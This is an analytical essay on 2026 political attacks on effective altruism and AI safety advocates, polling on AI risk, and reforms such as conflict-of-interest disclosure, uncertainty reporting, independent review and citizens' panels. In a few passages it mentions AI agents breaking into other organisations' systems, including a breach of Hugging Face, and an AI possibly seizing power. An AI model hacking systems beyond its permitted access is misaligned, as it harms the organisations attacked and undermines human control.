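Sacks argued that the donations had shifted public opinion, citing polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have had little influence on how the public feels about AI.

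The accusers seem to agree more about who is exerting hidden influence than about its purpose. The critics of 2023 thought the network would protect the leading AI companies, whereas Sacks thought it would cripple the American industry. Both could be partly right, since expensive rules might slow every company and hurt the small ones most.

Other publications repeated the charge during 2026. A New York Post investigation, reposted on a blog as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* said that six grantmakers close to the movement spent $1.25 billion in 2025. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) warned about the political influence that AI company staff could buy with their pledged shares.

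### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The government joined the attack on effective altruism a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when several heads of AI companies were also calling for slower development. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax". At about the same time, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy.

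The following week a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser who did not work there wrote it. The adviser wrote that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built it, and called his family's ties to it "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect these directly to Amodei.

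The administration's policy was less hostile to AI safety than its slogans. Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the voluntary accord that led the companies to promise safety teams and outside auditors.

Writers on the left also attacked the movement, for different reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's hostility but argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the philosophy because it justified hoarding wealth. Jacobin followed in November and charged that the movement mostly funds itself. Conservative columns, including *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), were still appearing in December.

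### How good is the evidence of coordination?

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, lays out the charge of coordination in detail. Wang alleges that effective altruists made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and that they exploited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, and the July letter from AI company employees about pacing AI development.

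Much of this evidence describes open advocacy. The July letter credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with helping to organise it. Encode lists financial supporters on its website. Wang found in federal records that Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, had given money to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic finances. Anthropic had itself announced its support for that group. These people certainly coordinated, as the organisers of any open letter do, but readers could find out who was behind the campaign.

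Undisclosed funding is more serious, and the better examples of it come from 2023. Horizon named its fellows on its website, but Open Philanthropy would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent on them beyond an initial grant of nearly $3 million. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

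That April a researcher at RAND, a think tank, emailed members of a network of policy groups a plan for licensing AI developers. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND said the plan was unfinished and that funders could not influence its conclusions. People often keep drafts private, and Bordelon reported no evidence that the money bought the plan. Still, a legislator weighing such advice would want to know who pays the adviser's employer. David Skaggs, who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

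Wang's claim of premeditation depends heavily on inference. For example, Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley was also a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but this was before FTX went bankrupt in 2022 and before Hedley's time there, so the grant is not evidence about a letter written in 2026.

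Wang also points out that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, that a Republican introduced another AI bill the same day, and that both legislators had accepted donations from Anthropic. Wang describes Lieu's bill as a direct response to the breach, although its draft predates OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators often have a bill ready and wait for an event that will get it noticed, so the early draft need not be a sign of planning.

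Links like these show that the people involved know one another and hold similar views. Ahmed and colleagues had described the same overlapping institutions in 2024 without alleging a plot. Proving a plot would take a message, a payment or a witness showing, for instance, that Coxon had arranged the timing of his resignation with the letter's organisers. The New York Post's word "embedded" implies that somebody placed the journalists in their jobs, which would also need evidence. The article's best-known example, the columnist Ezra Klein, has publicly asked New York Times readers to donate.

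### The critics' interests and the movement's answer

Many of the attackers had something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and strict regulation could reduce the value of technology investments. Huang, who heard Trump's "hoax" remark in person, sells the chips that AI companies train on. The administration worried that a slowdown would help China and sink a stock market lifted by AI shares, according to Forlini. The Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had also invested in an AI company. The left-wing magazines have a political interest, since they oppose the power of billionaires in general.

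Politics also helps to explain why Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei, even though Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had called for slowing AI development as well. Sources told Curi and Caputo that they considered Amodei an easy foil before the midterm elections because of his politics and his focus on safety. His company had also fallen out with the administration earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

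Effective altruists mostly answered that outsiders had misunderstood them. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Zachary Robinson said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. He saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, though he admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader is evidence against a centrally run conspiracy, but it also means that nobody can answer for the whole movement or disclose all its finances.

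Robinson added that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. That may be true of the movement as a whole, but Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for long-term risks, mainly AI, were more than three times its grants for global health.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, defended its record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that AI agents have since broken into other organisations' systems. The reply is relevant because people reasonably judge experts by whether their predictions come true. But hacking a database during a test is still far from causing human extinction, so the breaches support the general warning much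 more than any particular estimate of extinction risk.

Other members distanced themselves from the most alarming claims. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, calls the people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity a loud minority. After many conversations, Olvera suspects that those who hold this estimate are outnumbered by those who think the risk is smaller but express certainty to spur action. This is one insider's impression, but if correct, it would damage the community's credibility more than anything in the White House memo, because it would mean that some people were misreporting their beliefs about the danger.

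### An argument about who counts as an expert

The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" is not about what AI systems can do, and neither is the complaint that effective altruists care too much about shrimp. Even if that complaint is fair, their warnings about AI could still be correct. Most of the attack was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. It presented the people giving the warnings as cultish, foreign-minded and bought, so that nobody would have to examine the warnings. The Edinburgh anatomists attacked the motives of the phrenologist George Combe in much the same way, but measurements also contradicted his claims.

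Trump's remark that robots will not take over is a prediction, and it could turn out to be wrong. Calling the danger a hoax implies that the people who warn of it are lying, which seems unlikely of researchers who gave up valuable shares in order to speak.

A more thoughtful version of the challenge came from Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years and likes a number of them. Rao (2026) says in *EA Safety* that their stated aims are mostly good, but that they are poor at doubting their own models, even though they are practised at expressing uncertainty within them, for example by lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%. They seldom ask whether another discipline or moral tradition might see something that their framework cannot represent, or "who is entitled to perform the prioritization". Accurate forecasts would not answer this objection, because Rao is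 asking why this group's way of comparing problems should decide which ones come first.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their philanthropy, and that the movement has contested ambitions to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expertise. Because the movement tells other people which problems deserve money, it should expect them to ask what qualifies it to do so, but it can also expect them to consider its reasons.

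### Did the community provoke the attack?

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, had warned the AI safety community about resistance two years earlier. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He does not mean that its members are selfish or even mistaken. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, withholding research, and favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants.

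Every group that wants to get something done seeks some power, but Ngo thought this community did so more than most other advocacy groups. He gave three reasons:

- Its members judge actions by their results, which makes power look useful.
- They feel unusually urgent and responsible, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late.
- They concentrate on elites with similar motives instead of building a broad movement.

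Ngo then argued that the world defends itself against groups that appear to be gaining power, whatever reasons they give. Outsiders cannot easily check a group's motives, and people often invent a noble argument after deciding what they want, so looking at who would gain power is a sensible shortcut. Ngo expected the struggles to get harder as AI became more important, because people who are very good at winning power would join them.

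He recommended work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control. He also advised members to care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already fear AI, and to stop thinking it was their job to ensure that everything goes well, because people who think this way try to control others, provoke a backlash, grow more worried and then seek still more control.

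A reader who later reviewed the post accepted its facts but thought its advice was nearly irrelevant. The reader believed that Americans have sorted themselves into two hostile political camps, so without electoral reform any issue that becomes prominent will also become polarised. On this view, AI safety advocates need prominence to get laws passed, so they must accept some polarisation, which better manners would not prevent.

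The events of September 2026 fit both accounts. The attackers focused on things Ngo had listed, such as the donors' money, the influence in government and what the memo called the "AI-doom pipeline". The attack also came just after AI risk had become front-page news, as the reader would have expected.

The two accounts differ over what should become partisan. If every prominent issue must polarise, as the reader suggests, Republicans and Democrats should come to disagree about the danger itself. By October 2026 that had not clearly happened. Members of both parties had sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and majorities of both parties told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Party attitudes to effective altruism already differed in 2025, which gives Ngo some support, because opinion of the messengers seems to have split by party before opinion of the danger did. However, voters may need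 longer than a few weeks to follow their leaders, so the reader could still be right.

### What polls show about belief in the risk

Three polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern, but they asked different questions. Forlini cites a Politico poll, without giving its dates or sample size, in which 63% of Americans believed that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from that September in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

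These figures cannot be combined into a trend because they measure different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned about it, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about their job or electricity bill.

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. That was only nine days after Trump's "hoax" remark, and a single poll cannot show growth unless someone asked the same question before. Even a real increase could have come from Coxon's resignation, the company leaders' warnings or new reports of AI agents hacking other systems, all of which reached the public within a few weeks of the attack.

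Americans were uneasy about AI well before September. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April about their feelings on advances in AI, and 54% said they felt cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical. Respondents could choose any number of words. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled that year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

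Some of this unease has little to do with extinction. In a poll Quinnipiac (2026) published in March, 95% of respondents wanted a human to read medical scans, either alone or with AI, even if AI proved more accurate. Sacks's theory that donors' money created the public's distrust does not easily explain this preference.

### Trust in the people giving the warning

People can believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust effective altruists or Anthropic. They can also admire effective altruists' work on malaria while thinking their fears about AI are silly. An attack on effective altruists or Anthropic could therefore succeed without changing poll results on AI risk. Measuring its success would require asking people what they think of those groups.

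Few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to have an opinion of it. In a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up (Jamie E and Moss, 2025, *Wave 2 of Pulse*). After asking people to explain effective altruism, the researchers judged that only 1–2% really knew of it, and less than 1% on a stricter test. YouGov had earlier reported awareness of 22%. The rebuttal *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* called that figure exceptionally unlikely, because 19% had claimed awareness in an earlier survey of 6,130 people but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

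Among people in the 2025 survey who knew of the movement, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower. These percentages come from roughly 50 to 110 people, many of whom may have sought the movement out. Singer relies on a similar finding in The Economist when he contrasts majority support for effective altruism, among those familiar with its ideas, with Trump's poor approval ratings. The comparison favors the movement, because nearly every American has an opinion of the president, including people with little interest in politics.

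The researchers also read a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. Of these people, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Democrats (67% positive) were more favourable than Republicans (50%). By the summer of 2024, positive responses had already dropped slightly since the previous survey, with a larger drop among Republicans. The September attack came more than a year later, so it cannot have caused this drop.

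The description called effective altruism a way of using "reasoning and evidence" to do good, gave comparing charities as its example, and mentioned AI only at the end. It was accurate, and Rethink Priorities, which also runs the movement's own survey, had no reason to write a hostile one. But many Americans will have first heard of effective altruism in September 2026, when it was described as the opposite of Americanism. Their first impression may be much worse than the survey suggests, and the attack could have given opinions to people who previously had none.

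A better test would put the same questions about AI risk and about effective altruists to similar samples before and after the attack, and compare the changes in each party. Half of a new sample could read the Defense Department's slogan before answering, which would separate the slogan's effect from that of other news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has part of a baseline for attitudes to AI. It surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, repeated some questions from February and March, and broke the answers down by party. Asking those questions again would show whether Republicans' views of AI changed more than Democrats' after September, but not whether either party trusted effective altruists less.

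## Which reforms make insider norms acceptable to outsiders?

The AI safety community can change the practices that outsiders object to, though it cannot stop politicians from attacking it. Reformers have proposed disclosing conflicts of interest, admitting uncertainty, letting independent people check the work, and giving outsiders a share in decisions. Some evidence supports each reform, though most of it comes from other fields, and any of them can go wrong.

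### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosure is a popular remedy partly because it lets everyone carry on as before. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it protects the people who receive advice. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a written suggestion.

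Estimators guessed how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average. The researchers paid some advisers when the estimators guessed accurately and others when the estimators guessed too high, which gave the second group of advisers a conflict of interest. Some estimators whose advisers had this conflict read about it in large bold type beneath the adviser's suggestion, while others never learned of it.

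| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers more biased. Their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators moved further from the advice after a warning, but not far enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

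Students tended to undervalue the jars, so the exaggeration happened to push the average estimate with disclosure almost exactly to the right value. Individual guesses were still further off with disclosure than without it, some too high and others too low. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second experiment, in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, avoided the problem of undervalued jars. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of local houses, about which they had much better information. Advice averaged about $204,500 without a conflict, $236,137 with a hidden conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. Disclosure again helped the advisers at the estimators' expense.

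Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes people's fear that rejecting advice will seem to accuse the adviser of bias. In one of these researchers' experiments, a man offered ferry passengers a choice of payment for answering a survey, either $5 or a lottery with a lower average payout. The lottery was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would earn a bonus if they chose it. Passengers trusted him less after this disclosure but found it awkward to turn him down. The pressure weakens when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict.

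These advisers could not avoid their conflicts, but many real advisers can. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first replicated the basic result with a dot-counting task. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when their conflict was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it. The researchers then let new advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded bad advice. Without disclosure, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure also raised the share of advice recipients who answered accurately from 14% to 35%.

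In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure discouraged conflicts of interest about as well as mandatory disclosure did. However, the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so not disclosing looked suspicious. Readers of a funder's website aren't told this, so if a grant page mentions no friendship, they can't tell whether there was none or the funder left it out.

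Other research is mixed. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In real life, bias is often unintentional, so neither side may notice it. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* tests advisers who have reputations to protect, and concludes that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI safety researchers have few large funders to choose from, so competition protects them less.

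The evidence suggests that disclosure works better as a deterrent than as a warning. A funder gains most from requiring staff to report a friendship early enough for someone else to take over the decision. The experiments involved strangers and small sums, so they don't measure how much bias this would prevent in grantmaking. The reform also reduces privacy somewhat, as Open Philanthropy found, and it can fail if staff treat the declaration as permission to carry on.

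### Admitting uncertainty

Experts often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text containing a statistic, for example that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read only that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

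The numerical range reduced trust very little. On a seven-point scale, trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55 when the text did not mention uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague sentence. Trust in the statistic averaged 4.52, 4.31 and 3.51, respectively. When the researchers combined their first four experiments, they found that a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but had no clear effect on trust in its source.

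In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers of an article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others also saw that the true figure might lie between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested migration statistics, which are more politically contested. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall but did not react differently to the uncertainty.

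*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about Covid-19. In a further British study that included projections of future deaths, numerical ranges again did little harm to trust. Vague statements of uncertainty, however, could reduce trust in both the numbers and the people who produced them.

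Within the AI safety community, AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this research that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." This is a fair reading for official statistics, where the ranges come from surveys or models that other people can examine. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is a personal judgement, and widening it to "between 5% and 40%" would not make it better supported. None of these experiments tested how people react to such a judgement.

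An AI company could still use the finding by surveying its staff anonymously about extinction risk, publishing the question and the full distribution of answers, and explaining that these are opinions. Outsiders would then see whether the most outspoken employee's view was typical. But critics could quote whichever extreme suited them, and headline writers could omit the distribution altogether.

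### Checking research independently

Outsiders can put more weight on a claim if someone with no stake in it has tried to prove it wrong. In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct based partly on this idea. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out eight principles, including reporting failed experiments, disclosing conflicts of interest, matching claims to the evidence and submitting important results to independent testing.

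The code's requirements increase with the stakes. A researcher exploring an early idea need only label guesses as guesses, disclose conflicts of interest and list the main uncertainties. A company that relies on a study to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet all eight principles. The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and challenge the argument for a claim, not to certify that a model is safe.

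Because some results are dangerous to publish, Navaie offers a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- L0: the researchers publish their code, methods and results, and their data where the law allows.
- L1: they publish the work but remove dangerous details, such as the exact wording of an attack.
- L2: they show sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, who can repeat or attack the work.
- L3: they announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the danger has fallen.

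A committee would have to approve any decision to withhold material. It would describe who might misuse the material and how, consider whether redaction would be enough, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public log would name the committee's members and the kind of material withheld. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members would be new to the case. Anthropic and OpenAI named no such date or committee when they announced the cryptographic weaknesses.

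The committee's rules require its independent safety reviewer to have no connection with the study, but apparently allow the reviewer to work for the company running it. They also let a company replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the relevant knowledge is a trade secret. Navaie partly addresses these weaknesses by requiring a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that justify releasing a model, the code requires a permanent body similar to the ethics boards that review medical research.

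Navaie examined ten alignment papers to find out how common independent checking is now. None cited outside work that replicated, audited or attacked its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common.

That conclusion is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The confidence interval allows for chance in a small sample, but not for coding mistakes. The measure also misses replication attempts made after a paper is published, which is when other teams usually make them. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. The pilot also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, which counts in the field's favour.

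Navaie also scored eight influential papers and describes their results for independent verification as "near zero". The four groups of papers averaged 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 out of 2, where 1 means that the researchers checked their own work well but nobody outside did. The scores therefore support the complaint about the lack of outside checks, but they also show more internal checking than "near zero" suggests.

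Independent testing takes time and money, and a company may fall behind its rivals if it alone adopts the code. Navaie suggests that conferences require such tests for important safety claims, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. A lottery would choose some of the claims to test, so researchers could not offer only their strongest work.

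Well-funded organisations might still produce impressive paperwork with little behind it, and the outside auditors promised under the White House accord could do the same. Claims are easier to check when there is a factual record, as there was after banks replaced their LIBOR estimates with real transactions, but no such record can prove that a model will never behave dangerously.

### Giving outsiders a share in decisions

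A citizens' panel is a small group of people who broadly resemble the population. Members hear from experts, discuss a question for several days and make a recommendation. The Cambridge review board did something similar in 1976, and the city council acted on its advice.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose among AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. In two medical scenarios, jurors preferred accuracy even at the expense of an explanation. In two non-medical scenarios, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. They cared less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume, which suggests that experts should not guess what the public wants.

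Two juries cannot represent the British public, and the researchers had chosen the systems and scenarios. That choice is a small example of Brian Wynne's broader complaint that the important questions are often settled before the public is consulted. A jury choosing between an accurate system and an explainable one, for instance, has little chance to ask who will own the system.

Online consultations can include more people but usually involve less discussion. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A test model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability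 rights, to Claude's rules.

The participants therefore had some influence, but Anthropic decided how much. Neither the juries nor the consultation gave citizens any power over whether a company should build or test a dangerous model. Those decisions would be harder for a citizen panel, because its members might need secret information and companies might not want to wait for them. Members who serve for years may also come to think like the experts, as some AIDS activists did. A company can guard against seeming to want only free publicity by promising in advance to publish the panel's advice and give written reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

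### Leave effective altruism, go public or persuade experts?

Members of the AI safety community also disagree about which outsiders to approach, and in whose name. Some want to separate AI safety from effective altruism. Their best argument is that a person can worry about AI agents breaking into computers without believing in longtermism or caring about shrimp welfare. A conservative legislator or a trade union might support safety tests more readily if doing so did not seem to endorse a controversial philosophy.

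Changing the name would not be enough. If a nonprofit dropped the label but kept the same donors, board members and hiring networks, a journalist could reasonably say it was hiding its origins. Real separation would require new sources of money and people, which are hard to find quickly.

Other members want to build a broader public movement, because people who bear the risk have a claim to help decide about it and legislators pay attention to voters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some evidence that direct discussion can persuade newcomers. After one event at Harvard, 60% of participants who had known little about the subject rated the risk higher than before, and none rated it lower. Of the participants who answered both surveys, 96% at least somewhat agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll.

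People who attend an event about extinction are unlikely to be typical, even of people at Harvard. The study also measured whether the audience came to agree with the warnings, which is different from giving the audience power or earning its trust. A broad movement would have drawbacks too. Many people who dislike AI are more worried about jobs or electricity bills than about extinction, and they will expect help with those problems in return for their support. More public attention could also make the issue partisan.

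The case for keeping to expert channels is that mistakes in this field could be serious and hard to reverse. Richard Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, warns that a movement with real political influence can do great harm through well-meant policies. His main example is environmentalists, who he claims "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. That goes too far, since nuclear power was never the only way to limit emissions, but he told his audience to discount his claims by about a fifth, and the comparison is still useful. Poor regulation could slow the adoption of safety techniques, and rules that concentrate control over AI could make it easier for a person or an AI to seize power.

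Experts can study a law's side effects before it passes and discuss an information hazard without publicizing it. Approval from a respected scientific board also helped the EPA defend its cancer guidelines. But private advice from a few well-funded people made critics suspicious of the Horizon fellows in Congress. Ngo does not think technical skill is enough. He also wants more careful thinking about politics, and people in influential positions who do the right thing even where no clear rule applies.

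Expert channels suit questions such as whether a test environment is secure, but they are a poor way to decide whether a company may build something that its own staff think could kill everyone. Knowing more about a risk does not entitle anyone to accept it on other people's behalf. The public needs a say in that decision, whether or not effective altruists are the ones asking for it.

### A grant to a housemate

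Suppose a programme officer at an AI safety funder wants to recommend a $200,000 grant for her housemate. He has a promising method for detecting when an AI model is lying, and he may well be the best applicant.

Suppose a grantmaker's friend and housemate applies to her funder for a grant. Under a strict disclosure rule, she would report the tie before anyone discussed his application, and a colleague would take over. Mentioning the friendship but staying in the room would be worse, because she might feel free to argue harder and her colleagues might feel rude doubting her. The funder could publish the tie alongside the grant or, if the housemates objected, say only that a staff member had a personal connection and took no part. An outsider might still worry that her colleague wants to please her. The conflict could also be financial, since the grant might help pay the rent on her home.

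The funder could admit its uncertainty by recording a forecast before making each grant, for example a 20–40% chance that the method will work on a new model. An outsider could learn little from one project, but after many grants they could check whether the forecasts were as accurate for friends as for strangers. If the funder had given friends' projects a 60% chance of success on average and only 30% succeeded, while its forecasts for strangers were accurate, that would be good evidence of favouritism. The funder would need to define success in advance so that it couldn't count its friends' disappointing projects as successes.

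People outside the funder's circle could compare the housemate's application with the strongest rejected ones after the names are removed. If he won the grant, a separate team could later test his method. But in a small field, reviewers might recognise his work or hope for money from the same funder. Computer security specialists would depend less on the funder but might know less about how AI models work.

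A citizens' panel of 18 people meeting for five days would take up 90 person-days, which is too much for a single grant. A panel would be better used to review the whole grant programme every few years. Its members could consider how much money should go to people the staff already know, and whether staff members' housemates should be eligible. They could not judge whether the lie-detection method was likely to work. An outsider would also still notice that the funder chose the panel and kept control of the money.

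The funder could avoid much of this trouble by passing the application to another funder with no ties to the housemate. That is easy in a field with many donors, but in AI safety the other funder's staff may know him too.
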